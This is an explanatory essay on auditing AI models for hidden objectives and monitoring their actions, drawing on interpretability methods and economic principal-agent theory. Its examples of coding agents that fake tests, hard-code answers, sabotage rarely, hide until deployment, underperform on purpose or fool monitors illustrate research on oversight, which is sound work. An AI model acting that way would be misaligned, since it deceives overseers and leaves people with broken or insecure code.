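# Using model internals to screen for hidden objectives and to monitor actions

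## What it means to audit a model's objective or its actions

Auditing an AI model means gathering evidence about whether the model does what its developer intends and will continue to do so. Auditors of large language models have mostly relied on prompting a model and reading its responses. With interpretability methods, they can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing a response. Auditors can use either kind of evidence to investigate the model as a whole, such as whether it pursues an objective that it conceals, or a single action, such as whether a particular response is deceptive or harmful. Economists have long studied a similar pair of problems between people, called adverse selection and moral hazard, and AI researchers now use both terms.

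A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, illustrates the difference between auditing an objective and auditing actions. Suppose a company asks one to fix a bug and judges the fix by the project's automated tests. The agent can repair the program, rewrite the failing test so that it checks nothing, or add a line that returns the expected answer only for the test's inputs. The test report looks the same in all three cases. Training that rewarded passing tests may have taught the agent to cheat, and may also have taught it to work honestly whenever someone seems likely to read the changes.

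The company's auditor can ask before the agent starts work whether the model fakes tests when it can get away with it, or ask at every edit whether the agent is faking this test. Answering one question only partly answers the other. The auditor learns a good deal about the model from catching a fake but very little from an honest fix, because an agent disposed to cheat has no reason to when the bug is easy. And an auditor who knew that the model cheats would still have to check each edit, since the agent might fake only one fix in fifty.

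### Principal, agent, type and action

The economist Stephen Ross in 1973 defined an *agent* as a party that acts on behalf of another, the *principal*, in some range of decisions. Here the agent is the AI model, and the principal is the developer or the company that deploys it.

A *hidden type* is a lasting property of the agent that the principal cannot observe. For an AI model, the relevant property is the objective it pursues. Hidden types lead to adverse selection. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, both sell at the same price, so owners of good cars keep them, and in the extreme case nobody trades.

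A *hidden action* is something the agent does that the principal cannot observe or judge directly, and it gives rise to moral hazard. *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963) described how insurance weakens people's incentives to limit losses they can influence, such as a fire made more likely by carelessness or a medical bill that depends on the choice of doctor. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) framed the problem as one between a principal and an agent, and derived the condition under which imperfect information about the agent improves on a contract that pays by results alone.

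Information about an AI model can be hidden from its developer even when the developer has access to it. Akerlof's buyer knows less about the car than the seller does, whereas a developer holds every parameter of its model and can log every command the agent issues, but lacks the understanding and time to make full use of them. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, observe that anyone with access can read the parameter values, but the computation they carry out is difficult to reverse-engineer. They add that monitoring becomes impractical once checking a task takes longer than doing it. In the running example, the faked test is visible among the changed files but stays hidden because nobody reads them all.

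"Objective" also has several meanings. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) allow two readings of an AI system's preferences. They can be literally the rewards used in training, or shorthand for coherent behaviour, where the system chooses as if it were maximising something. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), who train a coding model alongside a second model that checks its answers in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, assume even less. They say an agent has an incentive toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable. An auditor can work with any of these definitions. But on the as-if reading, the coding agent's type is just a summary of what it would do across many situations, so the distinction between type and action starts to become less clear.

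### How the two audits differ

| | Type screening | Action monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A whole model | One response, or one step such as a file edit |
| Timing | Usually before release, again for each new version | While the model is working |
| Number of verdicts | One per version | One per response or step, so possibly millions |
| Remedies after a bad verdict | Withhold the model, retrain it, or release it with fewer permissions | Block or redo the step, pass it to a person, penalise it in training |

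A team screening a model for a hidden objective gives one verdict and can spend weeks on it, while a monitor has to check every edit, so each check must use little compute. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of fake edits and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and the agent makes a million honest edits and a hundred fake ones. The monitor then raises about 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A screening team makes far fewer mistakes, but if it wrongly clears a model, the fault will be present in every copy of that model and every task it performs.

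The remedies also differ in what they change. Blocking a faked test leaves the disposition to fake tests unchanged. Withholding the model removes that disposition, but also loses all the model's honest repairs. *Disciplining* falls between the two. It means getting a misaligned agent to behave well because of the consequences it expects from behaving badly. Agarwal and colleagues take this idea from the economics of crime, where an offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. But they also note that in AI the penalty is typically an update to the model's weights. This weakens the comparison with human offenders, because the update, unlike a fine, produces a slightly different model. A remedy aimed at a model's actions may therefore change its type, for better or worse.

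Judgments about an agent's individual actions also add up to evidence about its type. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, define an agent's reputation as the belief about its type that an observer should hold after seeing its record. The record helps an observer judge future work only if that work resembles what the agent has done before.

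### Tools that read a model's internals

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them.

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one for the coding agent, a researcher collects edits known to be fake and edits known to be honest, records the activations h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the fake edits and low for the honest ones. Probes are well suited to monitoring because the model has already computed the activations, so scoring a new edit takes only a little arithmetic. They can also be used for screening if the auditor runs the model on a large set of prompts and studies the pattern of scores. However,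 a researcher can only build a probe for a property they already have examples of.

*Sparse autoencoders* don't need such examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers look at which texts activate an entry and give it a name, such as "test files" or "concealment". The method suits an auditor who is screening a model without knowing what might be wrong with it. Once an entry has a name, a monitor can track it at each step.

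An experiment in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reduces this kind of audit to a simple decision. It randomly pairs each test comment with one of two models, one trained on toxic internet comments and the other on non-toxic ones. The auditor sees the comment, the model's continuation and the output of a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units, and must flag the model or let it pass. This is type screening because the auditor judges how the model was trained, even though the evidence comes from a single comment. The much more extensive *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, and those audits also judge the model.

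*Steering* alters activations while the model runs. A researcher might find the activation direction associated with being observed, subtract it, and see whether the coding agent starts faking tests. If it does, the auditor has learned something about what type of model it is. Steering can't show whether an edit the agent has already made is fake, so it is the one tool here used mainly for screening, though a deployer could leave it on to push behaviour in a preferred direction.

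Researchers have also trained language models to *describe activations*. These models take another model's activations and a question in English, and answer in English. The question can be about the audited model's general aims or about the edit it is making now, so the tool can be used for both audits. Each answer requires running a second language model, which is a reason not to ask at every step.

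A model's good outputs are weak evidence of why they are good, which is the general case for examining its internals. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that methods which shape or test behaviour struggle to produce evidence that an overseer can verify, and that examining and intervening on hidden computations can supply causal evidence. The claim about causal evidence fits steering better than probes, because a probe's score shows only that the activations resemble those in its labelled examples, and they may do so for harmless reasons.

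### The economic terms in AI writing

Economists built their models of agency for principals such as employers and insurers, and the models fit AI only loosely. Most assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas the developer of a coding agent may have considered that it could edit tests but not that it could tamper with the program that runs them. Few have an agent more capable than its principal. Most also assume a wage and a court to enforce the contract, while a developer gets work out of an AI model by training it. Small changes in the assumptions can also overturn the results. The classification is therefore easier to apply to AI than the theorems are, though different writers have drawn even the classification differently.

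Zhang and colleagues picture AI agents competing for paid work, and by an agent's type they mostly mean its ability. A client cannot see the agent's type or effort, and can pay only according to the value of the result, which depends partly on luck. Their example of adverse selection is a new agent whose benchmark scores poorly predict its performance on real work. Their example of moral hazard is agents that pad their answers because clients pay by the token. They also warn that much of an agent's work, such as changes to background files, is hard to trace.

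Rauba and colleagues apply the terms moral hazard and adverse selection to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal of its own. Moral hazard covers hidden actions, where a model is misbehaving now and concealing it, and calls for better monitoring or feedback on outcomes. Adverse selection covers hidden types, where a model manages its principal's beliefs about what sort of model it is so that it can win trust and deployment and use them later. It calls for stronger screening and evaluation. Economists draw the line between the two at the signing of a contract, and Rauba and colleagues concede that the line is "less clear" for models, which don't sign one. They propose treating deployment outside the AI lab's security team as the contract. By that definition, a coding agent that hides its habit of faking tests until release is a case of adverse selection, and each test it fakes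 afterwards is a case of moral hazard.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) links both moral hazard and adverse selection to opaque model internals. Moral hazard arises when nobody can fully observe a system's internal operations, and the counterpart to adverse selection is the black-box nature of current models. On this account, a method that made the internals legible would ease both problems. Rauba and colleagues doubt that a principal who could observe an agent's internal states could reliably infer its intent from them. LaCroix seems right that the two problems share an obstacle, since an auditor faces the same unreadable network before and after release. But a verdict on a model's type still differs from a verdict on its actions, and that distinction is more useful than the shared obstacle for deciding what to do with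 a finding.

The two papers also differ over where bad objectives come from. LaCroix holds that an AI system has no inherent values and that conflict arises because people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models pursued goals nobody had explicitly instilled. An auditor looks for the same thing under either account. The test-faking agent fits both, since its developer rewarded passing tests as a stand-in for working code and never asked it to fake them.

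Papers also disagree about what an agent's "type" includes. *Friend or Foe* (2025) recognises just two types, an aligned AI that wants to help the human designer and a misaligned one that wants to hurt them, and it studies how to limit the AI's discretion instead of how to test for the difference. Neither type fits the coding agent, which may wish the company no harm and simply be disposed to get tests to pass. Bergemann and colleagues define type more broadly, to include the agent's preferences, the actions it can take, and the information it has. Their principal needs both honesty, so that the agent reveals its type, and obedience, so that it then does as instructed, because an agent might lie about its type and then disobey the instructions it received as a result. Mixing the two problems is not new. Akerlof remarked in a footnote that "moral hazard" in its broader sense includes adverse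 selection.

### Objectives that are active only in rare situations

A model's type is how it would respond to inputs that it may never have received, so it is harder to pin down than a used car's quality, which is the same whoever drives it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes a model's behaviour as a rule that assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution over responses. An action is then one draw from one distribution, and the type is a feature of the whole rule. Agarwal and colleagues likewise give the solver in their model a separate probability of an aligned answer for every prompt. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI system's preferences usually depend on its instructions, such as an order to make a million dollars.

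Suppose a coding agent fakes tests only when the prompt mentions a deadline and the project has no human reviewer, and that this happens in one task out of 100,000. If an auditor tries n tasks drawn at random from ordinary work, the probability of never encountering the behaviour is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of tasks that trigger it. For 10,000 tasks, that is about 90%. Yet a million tasks in deployment would produce around ten fakes. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* makes the general point that an audit can measure only what its method of gathering data exposes.

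Either audit can miss such an objective. Before the deadline appears, the model behaves well, so neither the screening team nor the monitor has any bad action to find. Once the deadline appears, the monitor has to detect ten fakes among a million edits, with no earlier misconduct as a warning. Calling the agent misaligned overstates what it does on nearly every task, but the fakes aren't isolated bad actions either, because they share a cause that the auditor could in principle have found.

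Probes, sparse autoencoders and models that describe activations all depend on the auditor's choice of prompts, just as behavioural tests do, because activations exist only while the model is running on some input. The weights contain the whole disposition, including rare triggers, so a method that could read an objective from the weights alone would not depend on the choice of prompts. Screening with activations needs only that a model which would fake a test under a deadline carries some trace of this disposition while doing ordinary work. Whether models carry such traces has to be tested by experiment.

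## How the best response depends on what a signal reveals

An auditor's finding about a model's objective is worth paying for only if it could change what the developer does next. A developer who would release or withhold the model regardless of the finding gains nothing from the audit. The best response depends on how much the developer would gain from an aligned model, how much it would lose from a misaligned one, and whether a misaligned model has an incentive to behave well anyway.

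### Tests that the agent cannot recognise

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a developer deciding whether to deploy an agent that is misaligned with probability π. Once deployed, the agent takes either a good action or a bad one. For the coding agent, these might be repairing a bug and faking its test. The developer gains G from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one, so G measures the benefit of good work relative to the harm of bad work. An aligned agent has the same payoffs as the developer. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the developer does not deploy the agent, both get 0.

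The developer cannot restrict the agent's actions or punish it, but can first run N simulated tasks and base the decision on the results. An agent that recognised the simulations would behave well in all of them and then do as it pleased in the real task, so the simulations would reveal nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore let the developer impose *imperfect recall*, under which the agent remembers none of its earlier tasks and cannot tell the real task from a test. A developer can easily remove the agent's memory by starting every task with a fresh copy of the model, but making a simulation look real is much harder.

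An agent in this position knows the rules but not whether the current task is real, so it has to choose one probability p of acting well and apply it to every task. Suppose the developer deploys only if all N test actions were good. A misaligned agent that always acts badly never reaches deployment, and one that always acts well gets there but then loses 1. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing every test times the payoff from the real task:

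pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p]

This is largest at p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1), so the agent does best by behaving well some of the time.

That choice helps the developer in two ways. The misaligned agent will sometimes act badly in a test and reveal itself, which Chen and colleagues call the *screening effect*. If it passes, it will still sometimes take the good action in deployment, which they call the *disciplining effect*. Adding tests makes the agent more careful, because p rises towards R/(R + 1), but also gives it more chances to slip. Chen and colleagues prove that the extra chances always outweigh the extra care, so the agent becomes less likely to pass every test. With R = 0.5, a misaligned agent passes a single test about 17% of the time and passes all five of five tests less than 0.2% of the time.

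### When to screen and when to discipline

Suppose the developer knows that an agent is misaligned but expects it to act well with probability p. Deploying it gives the developer an expected payoff of pG − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(G + 1). The agent's expected payoff is (1 − p)R − p, which is positive when p is below R/(R + 1). If it had to behave well more often than that, it would rather not be deployed. Both sides can gain only if R/(R + 1) is greater than 1/(G + 1), which simplifies to R > 1/G.

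When R ≤ 1/G, a misaligned agent is not willing to behave well often enough to be worth deploying. The best the developer can do is reject every misaligned agent and deploy every aligned one, for a payoff of (1 − π)G. When R > 1/G, the developer does better by deploying both types, with the misaligned one behaving well as often as it is willing to. This adds π(RG − 1)/(R + 1) to the payoff.

Two cases with π = 0.2 show the difference.

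| Policy | G = 1, R = 0.5 | G = 4, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy without testing | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Perfect screening | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Maximal disciplining | 0.73 | 3.67 |

In the first case, the developer needs good behaviour at least half the time, but a misaligned agent will behave well at most a third of the time. In the second, the developer needs good behaviour only a fifth of the time and can get it two-thirds of the time. A misaligned agent that behaves well that often is worth 2.33 to the developer. The developer would therefore do better with a good disciplining scheme than with an auditor who identified every misaligned agent with certainty and had them all withheld.

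In the second case, the disciplining scheme uses a lenient pass mark. The developer deploys any agent whose share of good test actions exceeds a threshold just below two-thirds. Over many tests, an agent almost certainly passes if it behaves well slightly more often than this threshold, and almost certainly fails if it behaves well less often. A misaligned agent therefore aims just above the threshold, and the developer deploys it even though it acts badly in about a third of its tests.

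The case for releasing models that fail tests depends on harm being small relative to benefit. If one faked test did a hundred times as much harm as an honest repair does good, G would be 0.01, and disciplining would beat screening only if R were above 100. For severe harms, screening is nearly always better in the formal model.

Disciplining also requires the developer to commit to the policy in advance. A misaligned agent that behaves well two-thirds of the time is worth deploying whatever its test results, but if it expects to be deployed anyway, it has no reason to behave well. The developer must therefore be prepared to reject an agent that would have been profitable. Chen and colleagues show that without this commitment, the payoff cannot exceed that of perfect screening. A company under pressure to release a product may find the commitment hard to keep or to make believable. If the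 agent also remembers its past tasks, testing without commitment leaves the developer no better off than relying on the prior probability π alone.

### What the tests assume

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) apply a similar model to a coding assistant that might plant security vulnerabilities. The company runs 1,000 tests, expects 10,000 real uses, and initially puts the chance of misalignment at 50%. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a fixed 1% of tasks, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. An assistant that plans around the tests but cannot recognise them would sabotage only about one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing every test and would plant about ten vulnerabilities in deployment. After a clean record, the company should still put the chance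 of misalignment at about 27%.

This looks much worse than the near-perfect screening that Chen and colleagues find, because the two agents lose different amounts by behaving well. In their model, a misaligned agent loses 1 by doing honest work, so it does little of it. The assistant in the second example loses nothing by working honestly, so it can wait. Mild misalignment is therefore harder to catch in tests, but it does less damage in deployment. If the misalignment is mild enough that the agent prefers honest work to not being deployed, Chen and colleagues show that the developer can get it to behave well all the time.

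Agents may also pick up clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose a misaligned agent if every clue it might see in deployment also has some minimum probability of appearing in testing. But if some clues appear only in deployment, the agent may do best to behave perfectly until it sees one. Kovařík and colleagues point out that more tests then make no difference. For a coding agent, a working password to a customer's live database might be such a clue.

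The tests also require an evaluator who can recognise a bad action. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that can "pretend", meaning it serves its own aims in a way the evaluator cannot distinguish from honest work. A misaligned agent with that option would never work honestly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most valuable tasks, such as those that require long plans, may also be the hardest to simulate and judge.

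### Acting on an imperfect reading of internals

Suppose the developer replaces the tests with a reading of the model's activations that flags 90% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones. Chen and colleagues assume that the developer cannot observe an agent's preferences, so this calculation extends their model. The calculation assumes that a misaligned model always takes the bad action in deployment, because it doesn't have to behave well to pass the reading.

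With π = 0.2, deploying only the models that pass gains 0.8 × 0.9 × G from aligned models and loses 0.2 × 0.1 from misaligned ones that pass. When G = 1, the net gain is 0.70, which is better than the 0.60 from deploying every model without a reading. When G = 4, the net gain is 2.86, which is worse than the 3.00 from deploying every model.

The reason is that deploying a model with probability m of being misaligned yields (1 − m)G − m, which is positive only when m is below G/(G + 1). This *deployment threshold* is 50% when G = 1 and 80% when G = 4. A flag raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 69%, which is above the first threshold but below the second. So when G = 4, the developer should deploy the model even after a flag, and the reading should not change the decision. The reading would be useful at G = 4 only if its false-positive rate fell below about 5.6%.

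A flag could still justify looking further. If the developer takes a second reading that is equally accurate and has independent errors, a model flagged twice has about a 95% chance of being misaligned, which is above both thresholds. When G = 4, withholding only models flagged twice yields 3.13, more than deploying without screening. A second reading that relied on the same probe or prompts as the first would tend to repeat its mistakes, and would add much less.

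These figures treat the detection rate as fixed, the same assumption that made the simple case for testing the coding assistant look so strong. Kovařík and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might know that auditors inspect their internals and act to make the inspection less informative, although they think this may be harder than fooling a standard benchmark. When G = 1, the reading remains worth acting on until its detection rate falls to 40%.

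The threshold also assumes that not deploying is worth nothing, but a principal can often do the job some other way. In an example from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, so always opening it earns her 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide. Bob learns one value that is not in the box, but his payoffs are Alice's plus 4 or minus 3. Suppose this shift applies only to opening the box. An unbiased Bob would earn Alice 2.33 on average. With the upward shift he always opens the box, which earns her 2, and with the downward shift he is too cautious and earns her 1.83. Alice gains nothing by delegating to either biased version of Bob, so finding out which one she has would not help her.

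### Responding to an alarm about one action

Most of a monitor's alarms are false when bad actions are rare, as in the earlier example of fake edits. If a coding agent takes a million actions a day and ten are bad, a monitor that detects 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the good ones still raises about 1,000 false alarms for nine true ones. The reading of internals wrongly flagged aligned models at a hundred times the monitor's rate, yet 69% of its flags were correct. Its flags were more often correct because one model in five was misaligned, while only one in 100,000 of the agent's actions is bad.

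A response to an alarm is worthwhile if the loss it causes is less than the harm it would prevent if the alarm were real, times the probability that the alarm is real. Here that probability is about 1 in 112, so the loss can be at most 1/112 of the harm of a bad action. Blocking an edit until the agent redoes it, asking the user to confirm, or running another check could stay within that limit. Withdrawing the model would lose a million actions a day because of an alarm that is almost certainly false.

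Even having a person review every alarm may take too long. At ten minutes each, the day's alarms would take about 168 hours. Suppose a slower automated check screens the flagged actions first, detecting 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, about eight true alarms and ten false ones remain, and a person can review them in three hours. But the two checks together catch only 81% of bad actions.

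The daily number of alarms would not reveal a misaligned model. False alarms vary by about 32 from day to day by chance, so nine extra would not stand out. Confirmed cases are much better evidence of the agent's type, and good conduct may become less informative once the agent expects monitoring.

### Inspection and penalties

Economists' standard treatment of checks that are too expensive to run every time is the model of *costly state verification*, which Robert Townsend published in 1979. In the model, a borrower knows how well a project has done, but a lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. In the basic version, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it, because a borrower could profit from making that claim falsely.

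*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a customer who buys text or code from an AI provider that may secretly use a cheaper model than it should. The customer first sees a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer or the results of a few software tests, and then decides whether to pay for a closer look. The cost of inspection can use up the entire surplus. In one example, the better model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, leaving a surplus of 1. But the first signal carries no information and a closer look costs 1, so the customer ends up with nothing.

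Random inspection can make checking cheaper. An agent that cares about penalties will behave when

inspection probability × penalty ≥ gain from misbehaving

where the penalty includes everything that the agent loses if an inspection catches it. If the gain is 5 and the penalty is 100, inspecting one action in twenty is enough. With a penalty of 1,000, one in two hundred will do. If an inspection sometimes misses a bad action, the left side must also include the probability of detection.

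Taken literally, this condition suggests raising the stakes without limit and hardly ever inspecting. Saig and colleagues find the same pattern with rewards: a customer could promise ever larger payments after an inspection while inspecting ever more rarely. They consider this unrealistic and study two restrictions, each of which prevents it on its own. Under the first, the customer cannot commit to a probability of inspection. Under the second, the payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment without one, so an inspection can lower the provider's pay but never raise it.

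These schemes work on a provider because it is a business that wants to be paid. The agent in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) also wants to be paid. It chooses a language model and how many tokens to spend on a task, and receives a share of the value of the result. In the paper's main case, a large enough share leads the agent to switch to the better model. But a language model with fixed weights has no expenses and no income to lose. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) makes the related point that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must understand what motivates the agent, or assume that it responds to incentives as people do.

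If nothing counts as a penalty for the model, the left side of the condition is zero and no inspection rate satisfies it. A monitor that blocks 90% of faked tests still cuts the agent's expected gain from faking by 90%. But the agent loses nothing when an attempt fails, so it may as well keep trying. Monitoring then intercepts bad actions but may not deter them. If the agent makes ten attempts a day, about one gets through each day.

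If an agent can't be deterred, the developer also has to check more of its actions. A tax office that audits one return in twenty can keep the other taxpayers honest if the fines are large enough. But if a monitor can only block what it finds, checking one edit in twenty leaves the other nineteen exposed. The first check therefore has to cover every action, which is another reason it should use little compute.

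Developers may still have some leverage. They can withdraw a model after a confirmed fault, which acts as a penalty if the model's choices reflect a preference for staying in deployment. Chen and colleagues rely on the same preference when they use tests to discipline a misaligned agent. Developers can also apply penalties through training, though this may teach the model to evade the detector. Neither penalty works like a fine, so the inspection condition is a poor guide to how well a monitor will deter a language model.

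### Limiting what the agent can influence

Sometimes a developer can neither learn an agent's type well enough to screen it nor count on deterring it. *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, studies how to limit the damage in that situation. In one example, a hospital asks an AI system which patients should receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital decides which facts about patients the AI system may use. The system then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and its report must agree with what the hospital already knows.

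Suppose the hospital knows that 25% of patients need the treatment, and gives the AI system a single attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. A misaligned system can claim that the 1% need treatment when none of them do. It cannot get the hospital to treat the 99%, because the hospital treats a group only if at least half of it needs treatment, and half of the 99% is about twice the number of patients known to need it. A misaligned system can therefore cause at most 1% of patients to receive treatment they don't need. An aligned system can also get treatment for at most 1% of patients, so the hospital limits the benefit as much as the harm.

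More generally, an attribute that singles out a share q of patients, up to 25%, can gain the hospital up to q or lose it up to q. If the AI system is misaligned with probability α, weighting these extremes by their probabilities gives an expected gain of (1 − 2α)q. The hospital should therefore give the system no information when α is above one half, and enough to pick out the full 25% when α is below one half. This cutoff is the same as the deployment threshold with G = 1. An intermediate limit suits a hospital that caps harm, for example by refusing to risk mistreating more than 10% of patients.

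The bound fails when about half of the patients need treatment, because the AI system can then plausibly claim that either group needs it. If 50% need it, the system could get the hospital to treat the 99%. Fudenberg and Liang find that the simple trade-off holds when fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment. If 40% need it, giving the system an attribute that could identify all of them risks mistreating the other 60%. Singling out just under 20% balances the possible gain and loss again. The hospital should choose this compromise when α is between one third and one half, and trust the system fully only when α is below one third.

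The limit works because it relies on outside knowledge that the AI system cannot alter. A company could restrict a coding agent to one small component of the company's software, but this limits the damage only if faults there cannot spread and the agent cannot change its own permissions. An agent whose only objective is to pass its tests would usually do less damage than the limit allows, since the limit assumes a system that knows the truth and does as much harm as it can.

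Bergemann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an agent that is biased but not hostile. In their example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent knows and the developer does not. It could be the share of a budget to spend on a project. The agent wants to overshoot it by a bias b, and the developer loses the square of any error. The developer would like to put a tighter cap on more biased agents, but every agent would then claim to have little bias. When any type can imitate any other, and no possible bias is too large relative to the cap, they prove that no menu of permissions does better than a single cap for everyone:

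cap = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

Here b̄ is the average bias and σ² is its variance, which measures the developer's uncertainty about it. With an average bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the cap is about 0.64. If the developer were certain that the bias was 0.3, the cap would be 0.70.

Ability tests can sometimes separate the types, because an agent can understate its ability but not overstate it. If more capable models are also less biased, the developer can safely give a looser cap to models that perform well, and does as well as if it knew each model's type. If more capable models are more biased, they will underperform to get the looser cap meant for less biased ones. Testing then doesn't help, and Bergemann and colleagues again recommend the same cap for every model.

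They also use the model to measure the value of interpretability, which they define as lower variance in the developer's beliefs about bias. Under the best cap, better alignment and better interpretability make each other more valuable. An AI model with a low average bias gets more freedom, so the developer has more to protect by understanding it, and better understanding makes that freedom safer.

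One of their results compares training methods. If average bias stays the same, reducing the variance can make the developer worse off. With an average bias of 0.31, and the bias equally likely to fall a fixed distance above or below it, this happens once that distance exceeds about 0.22. The cap restrains the very biased models, while the nearly unbiased ones use their freedom well, so the developer can prefer a training method with varied results to one that reliably produces a moderate bias. This does not imply that auditing a particular model would hurt the developer. A developer who read the model's bias before setting its cap could always ignore the reading, and so could not lose by having it, provided that the reading did not change how the model behaved.

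## When watching actions makes hidden objectives harder to see

Developers usually monitor an agent in the hope of changing its behaviour, but any change also affects what the behaviour reveals about the agent's objective. Political economists have studied this problem in elections, which voters use for two purposes. The prospect of losing office gives politicians a reason to work hard, which economists call *discipline*. Voting also lets the public keep good politicians and remove bad ones, which they call *selection*. A developer pursues discipline by monitoring actions and selection by screening for hidden objectives.

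### Punishing a politician and choosing a better one

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls an agent accountable when it is obliged to act for a principal who can reward or punish it. His chapter contrasts selecting good types with sanctioning poor performance, and later writers have drawn from it an argument that voters cannot do both. Suppose a town's voters threaten to remove any mayor who lets the roads decay. By election day the decay has already happened, so a voter who cares about the future will keep the mayor if she looks better than her challenger and drop her if she looks worse, whatever the state of the roads. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, argue that because forward-looking voters always choose the candidate they expect more from, a rule that only punishes past performance is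 not optimal for them.

A voter's threat to remove a politician is credible if the voter is exactly indifferent between the candidates. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), note that early models of elections relied on this indifference. All politicians in those models were alike, so voters lost nothing by replacing one, and politicians' discipline depended on how voters happened to choose when indifferent. A developer's threat to withdraw a coding agent that fakes tests has the same credibility problem, especially if the only replacement is a worse model.

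Aruoba and colleagues reply that the same decision can serve both aims when politicians differ in whether they need watching. In their model, a good governor always works hard, while a bad one does so only when he has something to gain. Poor results are therefore evidence that a governor is bad, and a voter who removes him for them is also choosing a replacement who is more likely to be good. The same holds for a coding agent disposed to fake tests when it can get away with it. A developer who confirms a fake has a forward-looking reason to withdraw the model, provided that its replacement is likely to be better.

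Fearon concluded that selection is usually the more appropriate way to view elections. Meirowitz (2003), in *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints*, quotes Fearon's conditions for this, which are that voters think they can barely observe or judge what politicians do, and that candidates differ in ways voters can partly detect. Meirowitz disputes the conclusion with a model in which everyone knows the two parties' different priorities, but only the party in office knows what the budget allows. Voters in the model do best by holding each party to its own standard, which partially controls both, and they prefer this to always electing the party closer to their views.

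Even when punishing poor performance and selecting good politicians call for the same vote, an effective threat of losing office makes it harder for voters to tell good politicians from bad ones. Aruoba and colleagues estimate the size of this effect for US governors. In their estimates, 52% of governors are of the good type. The chance of a second term leads 27% of the bad ones to work hard in their first, which raises the share of all governors working hard by 13 percentage points. But voters then re-elect more bad governors because they look like good ones, which reduces the selection effect by about 30%. Voters still gain 4.2% in welfare compared with a single-term limit, and about two-thirds of that gain comes from discipline. These figures depend on the model being right and on approval ratings being a fair measure of governors' performance.

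### When effort hides the type

Mimicking requires a bad governor who knows that he is bad. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, show that incentives can hide types even without any intention to deceive. In their model, voters see only

outcome = f(effort, type) + noise

where type is ability. Politicians do not know their own ability, so able and less able ones choose the same effort. Voters try to infer ability from the outcome, and the noise is equally large at every level of effort. What matters is therefore the gap between what the two types produce at the effort they actually make.

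Effort and type are *substitutes* if more effort narrows this gap, and *complements* if more effort widens it. A politician on bad terms with the civil service gains more from supervising it closely than one whose officials already cooperate, so supervision and good relations are substitutes. Designing an ambitious reform is more productive for a politician whose officials will carry it out, so reform design and good relations are complements. Ashworth and colleagues prove that stronger incentives make outcomes less informative about type when effort and type are substitutes, and more informative when they are complements. "Less informative" here means that a voter deciding whom to keep can never do better with the less informative outcome.

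The loss of information can outweigh the extra effort. In one example, 60% of politicians are able, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Effort | Less able politician | Able politician |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 39 |
| Medium | 35 | 37 |
| Minimum | 0 | 36 |

Moving from medium to high effort raises the average first-term outcome from 36.2 to 38.6. It also halves the gap between the types, and the chance that the second-term politician is able falls from 76% to 69%. Nobody can be re-elected after the second term, so everyone makes the minimum effort during it, and an able politician produces an outcome of 36 while a less able one produces zero. Over both terms, voters get about 63.7 with medium effort and 63.5 with high effort. They do slightly worse under the stronger incentive because ability matters most in the second term, when the incentive is gone.

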